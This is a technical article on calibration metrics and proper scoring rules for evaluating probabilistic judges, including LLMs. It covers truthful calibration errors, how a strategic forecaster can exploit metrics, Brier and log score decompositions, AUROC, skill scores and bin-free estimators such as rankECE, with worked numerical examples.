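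The same argument applies to the Laplace kernel, whose value $e^{-|u-v|}$ is the probability that two reports $u$ and $v$ share a bin when edges fall at random along the line, on average one per unit of length. The square of the Laplace kernel calibration error is therefore truthful too, but the measure normally takes the square root, which makes it untruthful. The root of ATB also has a lower expected value for the constant judge than for the honest one in the example with 0.2 and 0.8. An evaluator who wants a truthful figure should use either measure without taking the square root.

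Averaging over boundaries lets ATB detect errors that change sign along the range, many of which two bins with a fixed boundary would miss. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB is at most 6 times the smooth calibration error and at least 2/9 of its square, so ATB can approach 0 only if smooth calibration error does too. ATB also changes continuously with the reports, and computing it takes little more than sorting them.

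### Little reward for knowing more

ATB removes the reward for hiding information but only slightly rewards revealing it. In the table, the two judges have the same expected score because the cases are fixed and their true probabilities average exactly 0.5. If the cases are instead sampled at random, their average true probability varies from sample to sample. The constant judge's predictions don't reflect this variation, so the honest judge has a lower expected score.

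The difference is tiny, however. For a calibrated judge, the expected ATB on $n$ randomly drawn cases equals its expected Brier score divided by $n$. Suppose half of all claims have a true probability of 0.2 and the rest 0.8. The honest judge then has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the constant judge 0.25, so on 1,000 cases their expected ATBs are 0.00016 and 0.00025. The constant judge's ATB has a standard deviation of about 0.00035 from sample to sample, so chance can easily reverse the order. If the constant judge always reported 0.55 instead of 0.5, its expected ATB would rise by 0.0025.

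*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* proves that, under a truthful measure, the better informed of two calibrated judges never has a higher expected error. Here, "better informed" means that someone could reproduce the other judge's reports by blurring or merging this judge's reports. The result does not guarantee a gap large enough to detect. If a measure is designed to approach 0 for every calibrated judge as the sample grows, the gap between the two judges must also shrink toward 0.

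### Outcomes that depend on each other

The derivation adds the variances of the outcomes, which is only valid if the outcomes are independent. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and their true chances are 0.25 and 0.75. A forecaster that gives both candidates 0.5 always has an ATB of 0, because one residual is +0.5 and the other is −0.5. A forecaster that reports the true chances has an expected ATB of 0.047. Outcomes are similarly dependent when an LLM judge grades several answers to a question that has only one correct answer.

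No other calibration measure can fully avoid this problem, as an argument based on one by Hartline and colleagues shows. Suppose a judge faces a long list of claims and thinks it equally likely that the outcomes are fair coin flips or that they alternate between 0 and 1. Its honest probabilities then alternate between 0.25 and 0.75. These are off by 0.25 in either case, from 0.5 if the outcomes are coin flips and from 0 and 1 if they alternate. Always reporting 0.5 would match the observed frequency in both cases. Any measure that reliably detects miscalibration will therefore give the constant reports a better score, even though the honest ones express what the judge believes.

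Such examples can't arise if the outcomes are independent, because the claims then can't all depend on a shared unknown. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using only one question from each group of closely related ones.

### Claims with more than two options

A judge that chooses among several options has more ways to misreport. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* extends the squared sums of residuals to these cases. For classwise calibration, it replaces each option's ECE with the truthful error. The same derivation also works for the whole list of probabilities at once.

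A judge can lower its calibration error this way when the evaluator checks only its confidence in the chosen verdict, because the judge's report also determines which verdict is checked. Suppose each of n questions has ten options, and the true probabilities are 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C. An honest judge chooses A with confidence 0.5, and its expected squared error with unnormalised bins is 0.25/n. Another judge hides what it knows by giving every option 10%, and the tie-breaking rule selects C. Its confidence of 0.1 is correct, so its expected error is only 0.09/n, even though its answer is wrong 90% of the time.

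The paper fixes this by adding the share of wrong verdicts, divided by $n$, to the measure. The expected totals become $0.75/n$ for the honest judge and $0.99/n$ for the other, so the honest judge scores better. The added term is at most $1/n$, so it shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows and does not affect whether the measure detects miscalibration.

The paper tested these measures on image classifiers saved at different points in training, each adjusted by temperature scaling. It then ranked versions of a single small network by each measure, using different numbers of bins. With ordinary ECE for the chosen class, the rankings from 5 bins and 2,000 bins had a correlation of −0.29. The correlation was 0.27 with the corrected confidence error and 0.90 with the truthful classwise error.

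These results support the classwise measure much more than the corrected confidence error, whose rankings still changed considerably. Another explanation for the stability is that, among nearly calibrated classifiers, the ranking mostly reflects how good the predictions are, not how well calibrated they are. This is because the expected truthful error of a calibrated classifier is a proper scoring rule divided by the sample size.

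The ranking guarantees hold only if any remaining miscalibration is small compared with the differences in predictive quality. According to the paper, this may not be true of language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because such training can leave their reported confidence poorly calibrated.

### Repairing a record over time

We have assumed so far that the judge submits all its reports before seeing any outcomes. A judge that learns the outcomes one by one can also use later reports to compensate for earlier errors.

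Suppose a forecaster has given 70% to 30 events, and only 18 of them happened. It then deliberately understates its confidence by giving 70% to ten more events that it knows are practically certain. If all ten happen, 28 of the 40 events given 70% have happened, which is exactly 70%, so its calibration error at that value falls to zero.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence of events, in blocks of three, where this trick always works. The first event in each block is decided by a fair coin flip, the second never happens, and the third always does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013, because the coin flips probably haven't split exactly evenly.

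A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 0.5. If the first event happens, it reports 0.5 for the second event, which it knows will not happen. If the first event does not happen, it reports 0.5 for the third, which it knows will happen. Each block therefore has two events forecast at 0.5, and exactly one of them happens. The remaining report is a correct 0 or 1, so the forecaster's ECE is exactly 0. Its smooth calibration error and ATB are also 0, although its Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's.

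The problem also arises outside artificial sequences. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error over $T$ forecasts grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of $\log T$, which grows far more slowly.

One solution is to select each forecast with probability one half, compute the smooth calibration error of the selected forecasts, and average that error over all possible selections. The forecaster does not know which past errors will count, so it cannot reliably cancel them. An honest forecaster's expected score is then at most a fixed multiple of the best score any strategy could achieve. This guarantee is weaker than exact truthfulness, since a strategic forecaster may still do somewhat better.

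### No exactly truthful measure for sequences

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure makes honest reporting optimal for every sequence, even if the outcomes are independent.

The main idea is easiest to see for measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose $n$ fair coin flips precede $n$ events that are certain to happen. In the very rare case where every flip comes out 0, an honest forecaster has reported 0.5 for $n$ events that didn't happen and 1 for $n$ events that did, so it looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster that reports 0.5 for the certain events too looks perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the $2n$ events happened.

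For large enough $n$, a complete and sound measure must give a lower error to the second record. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected score by misreporting only in this case and being honest in every other. The general proof turns a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one by changing one forecast at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and a forecaster can gain by misreporting at that step, even if the measure takes order into account.

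The unavoidable gain may be very small. With 20 coin flips, the chance that all come out 0 is about one in a million, and the gain the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are very close to truthful. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from smooth calibration error, replace negative results with 0 and add a small multiple of the Brier score. As the sequence grows, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected score to the lowest possible expected score approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

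People who act on forecasts also need a measure that limits how much they can lose by trusting the forecasts instead of always relying on the base rate. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that any complete measure with this guarantee is far from truthful on some sequences. One reason is that a user's best action can change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Another is that forecasters can score better on some of these measures by exaggerating their uncertainty.

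The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, so that they rarely fall exactly on a threshold. Qiao and Zhao propose a measure for this setting that takes a random half of the forecasts and sums the residuals for those below a cutoff, choosing the cutoff that makes the total largest in absolute value. The measure limits users' losses and is truthful up to a factor that grows very slowly as the noise shrinks.

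Over a long sequence, a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can make its calibration error arbitrarily small, whatever the outcomes, by adjusting its reports to its past record. For this reason, Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that evaluators should use the Brier score to test a forecaster's expertise.

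## What do proper scoring rules show that calibration error does not?

Calibration measures compare averages over groups of predictions. A scoring rule scores each prediction separately once the outcome is known, and the judge's overall score is the mean of these scores. The rule is proper if a judge gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Because each prediction is scored before averaging, an error in one cannot cancel an error in another.

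### Why honest reports score best

If a judge reports probability $p$ for a claim, and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, the Brier score of that prediction is $(p-y)^2$. The log score is $-\ln p$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is false. Lower is better for both, although some authors reverse the signs. If the judge reports 0.8 and the claim is true, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log score is 0.22. If the claim is false, the Brier score is 0.64 and the log score is 1.61.

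Now suppose the claim is true with probability $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,(p-Y)^2 &= q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\\ &=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).\end{aligned}$$

The judge cannot change the second term, and the first is 0 only if $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) gives the same derivation for any number of outcomes. For the log score, the derivative of the expected score with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$. The derivative is negative when $p<q$ and positive when $p>q$, so the expected score is again lowest at $p=q$.

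Some natural scores fail this test. Under the absolute error $|p-y|$, a judge whose belief is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but 0.30 if it reports 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* against a similar linear score, which is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

The formula also shows that withholding information worsens a judge's expected Brier score. If a judge could report $q$ but reports the base rate instead, its expected score rises by the squared difference between the two.

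### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. To derive them, group the cases by identical report. Group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, all with report $f_k$, and a fraction $o_k$ of them turn out true. By the same algebra as before, the average Brier score in the group is

$$(f_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k).$$

Next, average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the cases. The frequencies $o_k$ average to the base rate $\bar{o}$, so the average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ is $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the variance of the $o_k$. This gives

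$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies for different reports spread around the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the Brier score of always reporting the base rate.

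*Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE corresponds to the reliability term but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. Nothing in ECE corresponds to the resolution term, so *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls this kind of calibration error "resolution-blind".

For the judge with 100 verdicts at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, the three terms give a Brier score of 0.011 − 0.0014 + 0.2059 = 0.2155. Reporting the base rate of 0.71 every time would have scored 0.2059, which is better. If all three groups had the same true frequency, random variation alone would give an average resolution of about 0.004, which is more than the judge's 0.0014. These verdicts therefore provide no evidence that the judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE of 0.08 does not measure that separation.

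The decomposition is exact only if all the reports in a group are identical. With wider bins, it leaves out the variance of the reports within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. Take the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68 when the true frequencies are 0.42 and 0.88. Its Brier score is 0.2146 (0.0400 − 0.0529 + 0.2275). If both reports share a bin, reliability and resolution are both 0, and the three terms add up to 0.2275 instead. The Brier score itself needs no bins, so this affects only the explanation of the score. (Fitting a non-decreasing curve instead of using bins also makes the terms add up exactly.)

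### Two judges at a base rate of 0.7

Suppose 70% of the answers in a large test are correct. Judge A reports 0.7 for all of them. Judge B reports 1.0 for half of the answers, 95% of which are correct, and 0.4 for the other half, 45% of which are correct.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
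| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |

A has the better ECE, but B has the better Brier score. B's miscalibration adds 0.0025 to its Brier score, while its ability to separate good answers from bad ones lowers the score by 25 times as much.

B's fault is also easier to repair. A recalibration map that turns 1.0 into 0.95 and 0.4 into 0.45 lowers B's Brier score to 0.1475. No such map can help A, because the map would have to turn a single number into different ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, for proper scores in general, recalibration can remove only the reliability term.

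Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that calibration metrics should play no role in judging how good a system's probabilities are. They would use these metrics only during development, to decide whether the system needs a recalibration map. They also object to the common practice of reporting ECE alongside accuracy, because the two numbers don't determine which system to use when one has lower ECE and the other has higher accuracy. A proper score gives a single ranking.

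### One false certainty

The log score reverses the ranking of the two judges. A scores 0.611. Of the answers B rates as certain, 5% are wrong, and a single such error makes its score infinite.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. B's infinite loss comes entirely from the reliability term. After recalibration, B's log score would be 0.443, much better than A's.

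Until then, B's log score depends on how many nines it reports in place of 1.0. It would score 0.467 at 0.99 and 0.577 at 0.9999, and it would tie with A at about 0.99997. Changing 1.0 to 0.99 improves B's Brier score by only 0.0005.

The two scores differ because they give different weights to different users. Suppose an operator accepts an answer if the report exceeds a cutoff $c$. Accepting a wrong answer costs $c$, and rejecting a correct one costs $1-c$. (With these costs, $c$ is the right cutoff for calibrated reports.) Averaging the cost over all cutoffs between 0 and 1 gives

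$$\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\quad\text{for a correct answer,}\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2}\quad\text{for a wrong one.}$$

This is half the Brier score, so the Brier score weights all cutoffs equally. Weighting each cutoff by $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the log score, which puts far more emphasis on cutoffs near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe how any proper score for yes-or-no events corresponds to some weighting of the cutoffs.

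The table shows the average cost per answer for three operators.

| Cutoff | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.027 |

B is the better judge for an operator who sorts answers for further review and can tolerate some mistakes. With a cutoff of 0.99, a wrong acceptance is 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A is the safer judge at that cutoff, because its reports lead the operator to reject everything. An evaluator who knows how bad each error is for the operator can score judges directly by their loss at the operator's cutoff. Ferrer and Ramos note that this loss is also a proper score, although not a strictly proper one.

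Many evaluators limit the score to avoid infinite losses, but this can make it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains LLMs to forecast events, shows that this happens when the log score treats any probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.001. If an event's true probability is 0.9995, a judge would then score slightly better on average by reporting 1. Clipping every report to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring keeps the rule proper, but the score no longer distinguishes between reports above 0.999.

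An infinite loss can also come from an error in the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyzes a model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fixed share of the recorded outcomes are wrong. If that share is 5%, a forecaster that knows every true probability improves its expected log score from 0.550 to 0.545 by keeping its forecasts between 0.09 and 0.91. When some labels are wrong, the log score thus rewards a forecaster for giving less extreme probabilities than the ones it knows to be true.

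### Stated confidence against agreement between answers

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found a trade-off like the one between A and B in real LLMs. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, they tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. They compared three signals of confidence:

- Stated confidence, for which the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". A fixed table converted the labels into probabilities.
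- An internal probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer. It learned to predict whether the model's answers would vary, not whether they would be correct.
- Agreement among ten answers sampled from the model for the same question.

All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the base rate of correct answers was 28%. Reliability and resolution use ten bins.

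| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement has a better Brier score than stated confidence, even though stated confidence has the lower ECE. Agreement's reliability is about 0.006 worse, but its resolution is 0.032 higher, twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays near the base rate. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question set, and in nine of these, stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration.

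Stated confidence has a lower ECE than the probe, but the gap nearly disappears with ten bins. Agreement has the highest ECE with either binning. The binned terms in the table reproduce the Brier scores to within about 0.001.

Before the results were known, agreement was expected to have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. On a larger set, which included questions with only some of the signals, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, and the difference between best and worst could easily have been chance, so an evaluator with only those figures would have called the signals equivalent.

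The study covers only one family of small models, and the 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations tested. Each combination had 500 questions instead of the planned 2,000. The automatic grader also marked some correct mathematical answers as wrong.

Stated confidence also depended heavily on how researchers asked for it. Confidence stated as one of five labels had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100, so the result may not hold for other prompts. The analysis also appears to use signals recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set. Part of the resolution may therefore reflect which combinations were easier rather than which answers within a combination were correct. Measuring agreement also takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

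### What a Brier score cannot certify

A Brier score mixes calibration with the judge's knowledge and the difficulty of the questions. A calibrated judge of fair coin flips scores 0.25. A judge that always reports 0.80 on a test where 95% of the answers are correct gets a better score, 0.07, even though its reports are off by 15 percentage points. Checking whether answers rated at 80% are correct 80% of the time requires the score's reliability term or another calibration measure, with all the problems of estimating it.

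Difficulty matters less when two judges answer the same questions, because the uncertainty term is then the same for both. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests LLMs on prediction-market questions, therefore compares two models only on questions that both answered, and averages the per-question differences between their Brier scores. It does not fill in missing forecasts, because models do not fail to answer at random. For judges A and B, 100 shared questions would give an average difference of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.023, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

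### Proper scores that disagree

Another objection is that evaluators can choose among infinitely many proper scores, and these can rank judges differently. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.8, and one judge reports 0.7 while another reports 0.9. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.17, but their expected log scores are 0.526 and 0.545, so the less confident judge does better on the log score. Machete proves that when two reports miss the true probability by the same amount, as here, the log score always favours the less confident one, while the spherical score, another proper rule, favours the more confident one.

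Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared the Brier and log scores of ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. One person came third by the Brier score and last by the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. With so few events, one or two such misses can determine a person's log score, so the correlation might be much higher in a larger test. Earlier researchers often found that the popular rules gave similar rankings.

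Bröcker shows that the better informed of two calibrated judges does at least as well as the other under every proper score. Rankings can depend on the score when either judge is miscalibrated or when each knows something the other does not, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter most. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) likewise advises choosing a score whose penalties suit the task.

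The choice of scoring rule can also affect what an AI learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same LLM to forecast news events with five different proper scores as the reward, then tested each version on 965 new questions. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier score. The Brier-trained version had the highest AUROC, 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the log-trained version. Their Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.165. Training with a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.095, not far below the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and repeated runs with the log and Brier scores showed that small differences in overall performance depended on the run.

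### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformed judge would have scored. Skill scores make this comparison explicit:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the judge}}{\text{Brier score of a baseline}}.$$

A perfect judge has a skill of 1, and a judge exactly as good as the baseline has a skill of 0. If the baseline always reports the base rate of the test, skill equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. Judge A has a skill of 0 and judge B has 0.29. The judge with 100 verdicts has −0.05. In the Qwen2.5 study, skill is about 0.15 for stated confidence, 0.25 for the probe and 0.28 for agreement.

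A skill score corrects for the base rate but not for other kinds of difficulty. Coin flips and simple true-or-false sums can both have a base rate of 0.5, yet the best possible skill is 0 for the coin flips and 1 for the sums. A skill score also combines calibration and resolution, so a value of 0.2 can come from a calibrated judge with modest resolution or from a miscalibrated judge with higher resolution.

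Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. The problem is severe if an evaluator computes skill for each question and averages the results. Against a baseline that always reports 0.7, a judge whose actual estimate is 0.7 would maximize its expected skill by reporting about 0.93, because dividing by the baseline's score makes errors on true claims count more than five times as much as errors on false ones. The evaluator should instead average the Brier scores first and divide once. Murphy showed that the benefit of misreporting then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

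### What AUROC adds and misses

AUROC measures how well the reports rank positive cases above negative ones. Ties count as half, so judge A has an AUROC of 0.50. Judge B has 0.80, and the judge with 100 verdicts has 0.55.

Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on whether true claims get higher reports than false ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that reports 0 for every true claim and 1 for every false one. Its resolution is as high as possible, because its reports separate the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC is 0. Its Brier score is 1, so the reliability term also shows the reversal. AUROC needs no bins and suits tasks that use only the order of the reports, such as choosing which 50 answers a person should check.

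However, AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, not on their values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. If judge B reported 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 1.0 and 0.4, its AUROC would still be 0.80, but its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.68. An operator who accepts only answers above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5, would then reject all of them.

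A high AUROC can also come from differences between sets of questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. A judge that reports 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Within each set its AUROC is 0.50, because its scores don't separate correct from incorrect answers to equally hard questions.

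## Can calibration error be estimated without bins?

Smooth and kernel measures avoid bins by measuring something other than the true calibration error. Other methods try to estimate the true error without bins. None of these other methods can work for every judge, because no finite sample can rule out a calibration curve that jumps from one reported probability to the next. They can work well when the curve is less erratic.

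### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

Suppose two cases receive the same report $f$, and the true frequency at that report is $q$. Each residual, the outcome minus the report, then has mean $q-f$. If the outcomes are independent, the expected product of the two residuals is $(q-f)^2$, the squared calibration gap. The expected square of a single residual is $(q-f)^2+q(1-q)$, where the extra term is the variance of the outcome.

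Judges with continuous reports rarely give two cases the same number. In September 2026, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* introduced rankECE, which uses neighbours instead:

1. Sort the cases by report.
2. Compute each case's residual.
3. Multiply each residual by the next one in the list.
4. Add up the $n-1$ products and divide by $n$.

With the cases in sorted order,

$$\mathrm{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1}).$$

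Here is the calculation for five cases:

| Report | Outcome | Residual | Product with the next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.28 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | |

The products add up to 0.54, so rankECE is 0.108. Multiplying each residual by itself would give the Brier score, 0.428. (Five cases are far too few for a real estimate, and these neighbours are not close together.)

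If several cases share a report, the evaluator can average the result over every order of the tied cases. For the judge with 100 verdicts at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, this gives 0.0044, almost the same as the 0.0045 from the bias-corrected squared error. The two methods are closely related, because when all the reports in a bin are identical, the corrected squared error for that bin equals the average product over all pairs of different cases in it.

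### What rankECE detects

The expected value of rankECE is between 0 and the squared true calibration error. With at least four cases, it is 0 if and only if the judge is calibrated. Unlike ECE, rankECE is therefore not inflated by chance on average, although a single estimate can still be too high or even negative.

The expected value can be too low if the calibration curve changes a lot between neighbouring reports. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proves that the shortfall is at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation (the sum of all rises and falls) of the gap $q-f$ as the report goes from 0 to 1. If the true frequency never falls as the report rises, $V$ is at most 2, so the shortfall on 1,000 cases is at most 0.003.

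The paper's main example is an oscillating curve. Suppose a judge's reports are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above the report and 0.2 below it, completing 25 cycles over the range. The squared calibration error is 0.04. Ten equal-mass bins would give only 0.0016, even with unlimited data, because most of the errors cancel within each bin. With 10,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.038.

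RankECE misses the error if the curve oscillates faster than the data can resolve. With 10,000 cycles and 1,000 cases, RankECE's expected value is at most 0.0002, because neighbouring cases are about as likely to have opposite errors as matching ones. A real judge is unlikely to have such a curve, but an evaluator can't use the data to rule it out.

A more practical weakness of rankECE is that it is noisy. For a calibrated judge with reports near 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.008 on 1,000 cases. The corrected squared error with ten equal-mass bins has a standard deviation of about 0.001, because it averages nearly 50,000 pairs instead of 999. A judge that is off by 0.10 everywhere has a squared error of 0.01, so a single rankECE estimate could easily be 0.002 or 0.018. If the calibration curve is smooth, little of the error cancels within wide bins, and they give a much steadier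 estimate.

The paper's experiments do not settle this trade-off. For four sentiment classifiers tested on product and business reviews, rankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. But the results are averages over 100 samples, so they don't show how much single estimates vary, and the binned estimates had no bias correction.

The guarantee for decisions is also loose with 1,000 cases. For an accept-or-reject decision, the regret relative to any order-preserving conversion of the reports is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{rankECE}+16/n}$, where rankECE is the expected value and $n$ is the number of cases. At $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 0.13 even if rankECE is 0.

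### A test of perfect calibration

For a calibrated judge and a large sample, rankECE is approximately normal with mean 0. An evaluator can therefore reject perfect calibration at the 5% level if

$$\mathrm{rankECE}>1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f_i^2(1-f_i)^2}.$$

With 1,000 reports near 0.5, the threshold is about 0.013. A second version is valid for any sample of four or more cases, but its threshold for the same reports would be 0.033. Given enough data, both tests detect any fixed miscalibration.

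In simulations, the large-sample test detected miscalibration about as often as a kernel test that compares all pairs of cases. For 500 cases, it took about 0.025 milliseconds, while the kernel test took about 60 milliseconds. However, the judge in the main simulation was badly miscalibrated, and events it gave a probability of 0.9 happened only 24% of the time.

The rankECE test is much weaker against a moderate error in one direction. Suppose a judge's reports are all close to 0.6, but only half of the answers are correct. With 1,000 cases, the test would detect this about 40% of the time. Comparing the average report with the base rate would detect it almost every time.

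Products of residuals can also help an evaluator choose between other estimators. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, treat each estimator as a predictor of the product of two cases' residuals from their reports. The evaluator fits the estimators on some cases and keeps the one that best predicts the products on others. The evaluator can therefore choose a number of bins or a kernel width without knowing the true error. The final estimate uses predictions for pairs of identical reports. Such pairs may never occur in the data, so the method requires the curve to be continuous.

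### Calibration error as avoidable loss

Another approach starts from proper scoring rules. If a judge is miscalibrated, replacing each report with the true frequency at that report improves its expected score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that the calibration error is the largest improvement any recalibration map can achieve:

$$\text{calibration error}=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]-\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)].$$

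Here $\ell$ is a proper score and $g$ is any function that converts one report into another. This difference is called excess risk. Ferrer and Ramos had also proposed measuring calibration by the improvement from recalibration.

Replacing a report $f$ with the true frequency $q$ lowers the expected Brier score by the squared gap, $(f-q)^2$. Recalibrating judge B, which reported 1.0 and 0.4, lowered the Brier score by 0.0025, the judge's squared calibration error.

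To estimate the error, the evaluator fits a recalibration map and compares scores before and after applying it. Any method that predicts outcomes from reports can produce the map, and the procedure also works when each report is a list of probabilities. Berta and colleagues used this procedure on an image classifier, fitting a new map after each pass through the training data. The classifier's calibration error and the loss remaining after recalibration reached their minimums at different times.

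### Fitting and scoring on different cases

Suppose a calibrated judge gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.5, and 55 happen to be correct. The map that best fits these cases turns 0.5 into 0.55 and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2475. The improvement of 0.0025 is due to chance, since the true frequency is 0.5. Over many such samples, the average improvement would also be 0.0025, although the judge's true error is 0.

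If the evaluator instead fits the map on 80 cases and scores it on new ones, the map makes the Brier score worse by 0.0031 on average, because chance usually moves the fitted value slightly away from 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to any judge. No map can improve the expected score on new cases by more than the best map does, so the expected improvement is at most the true calibration error. Cross-validation lets the evaluator use all the data by dividing the cases into groups, called folds, and scoring each fold with a map fitted on the others. The result is a lower bound only in expectation, so a single estimate can still exceed the true error by chance.

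The bound can be far too low if the map cannot follow the calibration curve. The earlier judge reports 0.62 and 0.68 equally often when the true frequencies are 0.88 and 0.42, so its squared calibration error is 0.068. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the reports, so at best it changes both to 0.65. This improves the Brier score by only 0.015.

Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, object to using lower bounds in sensitive applications, where underestimating an error can be dangerous. They propose an upper bound based on the proper score itself. The Brier score is always at least as large as the squared calibration error, and evaluators can estimate it without bias. But this bound is usually loose. For judge B, it limits the root of the squared calibration error to at most 0.39, while the true value is 0.05.

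Their approach is more useful for measuring how much a recalibration map helps. If the map never sends two different reports to the same value, it leaves the judge's resolution unchanged, so any drop in the expected Brier score equals the drop in squared calibration error. An evaluator can estimate this drop without bias on new cases, even without knowing the calibration error before or after recalibration.

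### From squared to absolute error

The Brier score gives the squared error, whereas ECE averages absolute gaps. *V-ECE* proves that no single proper score can produce the absolute gap. For the penalty to grow in proportion to the error, the function behind the score would need a sharp corner at every possible report, which is impossible.

The paper's estimator, V-ECE, instead uses a different proper score for each report, with a corner at that report. The calculation is simple:

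1. Divide the cases at random into five folds.
2. Fit a recalibration map on four of them.
3. Apply the map to the reports in the remaining fold. For each case, record $y-f$ if the map raises the report, $f-y$ if it lowers it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average the recorded values.
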